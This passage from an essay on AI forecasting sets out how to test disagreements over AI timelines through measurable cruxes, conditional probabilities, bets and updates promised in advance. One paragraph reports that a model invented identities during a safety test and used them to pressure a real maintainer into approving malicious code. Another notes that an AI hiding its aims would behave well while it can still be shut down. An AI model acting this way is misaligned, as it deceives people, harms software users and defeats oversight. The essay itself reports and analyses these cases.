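| AI research speeds itself up | Progress when experimental compute grows no faster than before | It keeps accelerating | It slows when extra chips run short | Yes, if companies publish the figures |
| Research skill becomes broad expertise | How much experience AI needs to learn a job with no automatic checks | Soon about as little as a person | Each field needs its own data and years of work | Partly, but the best test comes after SAR |
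| Expertise changes the economy | Growth after AI matches experts in most fields | It jumps within a few years | It rises gradually over decades | Probably not for early decisions |
| Capable AI becomes dangerous | Behaviour in situations the AI doesn't recognise as tests | Control gets harder as AI improves | Ordinary oversight keeps up | Warnings could, but proof might not |

Of these, the speed-up in research is the easiest to test soon. Erdil described the strong version of the claim as a loop in which AI makes so much better use of the same chips, and roughly the same amount of real-world data, that a company might make ten years of progress in six months. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee its actions, and how they allocate computing power.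 Figures on compute could show whether Tadepalli is right about the extra experiments, but only if they go back to before the acceleration began and outsiders can check them. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of how the company divided its compute between capabilities and safety.

Broad expertise is harder to measure, but some evidence could come before SAR. AI research has been speeding up for about a year. If the gains carry over easily, AI should also be improving faster at work that a computer can't grade, such as managing a project or advising a client. If they don't, progress on such work should stay near its old rate while the benchmark index rises faster. Epoch AI's hand-graded tasks and the freelance projects could show which is happening if the same people repeat them often enough with the same standards.

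Learning on the job is a stricter test. Patel has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result. Kokotajlo thinks such limitations will disappear fairly quickly once AI does all the research. An AI that could learn an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of ordinary experience would be strong evidence for his view. But his theory predicts this after SAR, perhaps only months before TED-AI, which would leave little time to act on the result.

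Economic evidence may come even later. Company revenue is available quickly, but it can give a false impression of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at a yearly rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic's 10-fold, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic made up more of the total.

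If two companies start with equal revenue and one grows tenfold a year and the other 3.5-fold, their combined revenue grows 6.75-fold in the first year and 8.3-fold in the second, even though neither company's growth rate has changed. Forecasters therefore need to look at each company's growth separately. World economic growth avoids this problem, but by the time statisticians had measured a year of 15% growth, AI would already have transformed the economy.

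AI systems' behaviour gives earlier warnings, but people disagree about what they mean. Bot Mutiny also reports Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude Mythos 5 invented identities during a test by the UK AI Security Institute and used them to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. People who expect humans to lose control of AI would predict incidents like this, but so would people who expect testers to find such faults and companies to correct them, so the incident alone is weak evidence for either view over the other. A better measure would be whether each new generation of AI misbehaves less often in tests unlike any it trained on, and whether fixes for one kind of misbehaviour also prevent others.

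Another important crux in the conversation with Kokotajlo, Erdil and Patel was how much weight to give the fact that current AIs mostly seem nice. This is hard to resolve by watching how AIs behave, because a safe AI and one that hides its aims would both behave well while people can still shut them down. Good behaviour therefore does little to distinguish between them. Evidence about why an AI behaves well would be more useful, if researchers can get it.

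### What to expect in 2027

Kokotajlo and Erdil ended their conversation with predictions for the following year. Kokotajlo expected superintelligence. Erdil expected AI that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and that can control robots well enough to do simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed.

Success at Erdil's two tasks would do little to show whose forecast is better, because Kokotajlo should expect it as well. Failure would be more informative. If AI still can't finish an ordinary video game by the end of 2027, that would count against Erdil's forecast, but much more strongly against Kokotajlo's expectation that AI would outperform people at nearly everything by then.

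Kokotajlo's prediction is more useful as a test. Suppose he gives TED-AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028, the middle of his group's range, and Erdil gives it 5%, which would fit his 10–20% over three years. If it arrives, the likelihood ratio is 10 in Kokotajlo's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 1.9 (95/50) in Erdil's favour, and someone who initially trusted them equally would then give Erdil about 66% of the weight. A year without TED-AI should therefore lower confidence in Kokotajlo's view but not end the dispute, especially as he has said that full automation of AI research might come in 2028 or 2029.

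People who expect gradual change agree with Kokotajlo's side about more of the near future than their reputations suggest. In November 2025, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor. They agreed that AI would matter at least about as much as the internet, and that it could still be failing at routine real-world tasks in 2029. They also agreed that nobody had solved alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what its designers intend, so safety could not depend on training alone.

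The article also records agreement on policy. All five wanted to keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own. They supported transparency from developers, independent audits, and giving governments the ability to track what AI companies were doing. They opposed any unmonitored self-improvement loop but wanted the benefits of AI to spread through the economy.

The main disagreement between AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor begins at the point where AI automates AI research. AI Futures Project has said the biggest dispute is over whether a self-improvement loop will happen within two to ten years. Both sides expected AI to fail at routine tasks before AI research is automated, so those failures are poor evidence for either. The audits that both sides support are more promising, because they could show whether the loop has begun while its effects are still hidden from the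 public.

### Conditional questions

Conditional questions, which the 2023 study used to look for cruxes, can also show which step in a chain two people disagree about.

Erdil's 20% probability that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029 could come from two different views. He might think SAR has an 80% chance of arriving by then and that, if it does, AI has a 25% chance of surpassing all the experts in time. Or he might give SAR a 25% chance of arriving and think the rest would then follow with a probability of 80%. If SAR arrived with plenty of time left, he would raise his estimate to 25% on the first view and to 80% on the second.

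Erdil's doubts about the feedback loop suggest that he is closer to the first view, though he has not given these figures. If he is, even strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research should barely change his mind. Asking for the conditional probabilities would make this clear in advance and show whether a study like METR's had much value of information for him.

Scoring these forecasts is more difficult, because if SAR does not arrive before 2029, nobody can check what would have followed. Questions about unlikely conditions therefore give very little evidence of who answers them well. AI forecasters could answer thousands of conditional questions with little effort, including many whose conditions will soon be met, but Alexander lists such forecasting as a challenge that researchers still have to test.

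A conditional probability can also differ from the effect of an action. Governments are more likely to halt AI development after a frightening accident, so a forecaster might correctly give a higher risk of catastrophe in worlds with a halt than in worlds without one, even if the halt itself makes people safer. Anyone using these forecasts to choose a policy needs to ask what would happen if the government acted today without a new reason to, and forecasts of that are even harder to score.

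### Bets

Betting discourages vague disagreement. Suppose Kokotajlo gives an event a 50% chance and Erdil gives it 20%. If Erdil sells Kokotajlo a 35-cent ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, both expect to gain. They first have to agree on how to decide who has won, and that agreement may be more useful than the money.

A normal bet on human extinction cannot work, because nobody would be left to collect the winnings. A lesser catastrophe might destroy the courts, the banks or the value of money. A person who thinks catastrophe is likely therefore has no reason to accept a promise of payment afterwards, however large.

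The sceptic can instead pay first. Suppose a sceptic gives a worried person $100 now, and the worried person repays a larger sum in ten years if there has been no catastrophe. If money would otherwise earn 4% a year and the worried person gives catastrophe a probability p, the largest repayment worth promising is

$100 × 1.04¹⁰ ÷ (1 − p)

| Chance of catastrophe within ten years | Largest repayment | Equivalent yearly interest |
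|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $148 | 4.0% |
| 3% | $153 | 4.3% |
| 25% | $197 | 7.0% |
| 50% | $296 | 11.5% |

The bet has become a loan, and its interest rate is a poor measure of low probabilities. Someone who gives catastrophe a 3% chance should pay only 0.3 percentage points more interest than someone who gives it almost none. The sceptic may easily want a larger premium than that for the risk that the borrower will spend the money and fail to repay. Even someone who gives catastrophe a 25% chance has no financial reason to take the bet at 7% if they can borrow from a bank at 6%.

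Bets on earlier milestones avoid the problem that the winner may not live to collect, but their prices can still be misleading. If AI makes people much richer, an extra dollar may be worth less to the winner. Someone who expects it to be worth half as much will pay only 25 cents for a ticket that they think has a 50% chance of paying $1. An observer could wrongly infer from that price that the buyer thinks the chance is 25%.

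Small, early bets work best, such as one on whether an independent evaluator will find a further speed-up in 2027. Bets can show that people mean what they say, but not why they believe it, so prizes for good arguments are a useful addition. Kokotajlo and colleagues planned to give away thousands of dollars for the best alternatives to their scenario, which would reward people for explaining how they think events will unfold as well as for picking the right side.

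### Updates promised in advance

Forecasters can also say beforehand what would change their minds and by how much, as Christiano did for the olympiad medal. This needs no opponent or money, and it makes surprises harder to explain away.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026), Greenblatt promised that he "would radically shorten" his timelines if the condition in the title were true. To meet it, Anthropic would have to value its AI as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast without AI. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that AI was already that useful.

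By October, Anthropic's staff were reporting three times the uplift Greenblatt had named, and Cotra's calculation from METR's study pointed to an uplift above 4x. But Tadepalli's reading of OpenAI's survey pointed to about 1.3x. Whether Greenblatt's condition has been met depends on which estimate one believes, so even his careful definition requires judgment. Narayanan has also said that he would significantly change his view if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, but people could argue for years about whether a product had met that description.

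Companies make similar promises. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met if progress reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. Its private central estimate was just below two, and Brinsa reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra thinks the threshold for dramatic acceleration has been crossed too.

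A measurement that could reasonably be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 cannot show whether the true value is above or below 2. Promises based on a single threshold therefore invite an argument about the measurement just when people need to act. It would be better for companies to take some precautions at a central estimate of 1.5 and more at 2, and for an outside evaluator to decide when a company has reached each level.

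A promised update also has to work in both directions. Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of passing every expert before 2029 and says that another doubling in the speed of research during 2027 would raise this to 50%. If she thinks such a doubling is 25% likely, she should fall to 10% if it doesn't happen:

0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%

If she plans to stay at 20% without the doubling, her present estimate is too low or her planned response is too strong. Tadepalli complained that people's reactions to recent evidence have been suspiciously lopsided in this way, with many badly frightened by METR's report. Writing down the planned response to each outcome would make this pattern easy to spot. It would also test people who expect slow change, since anyone who counts a year without a speed-up as support for their view should be prepared to lose confidence after a year with one.
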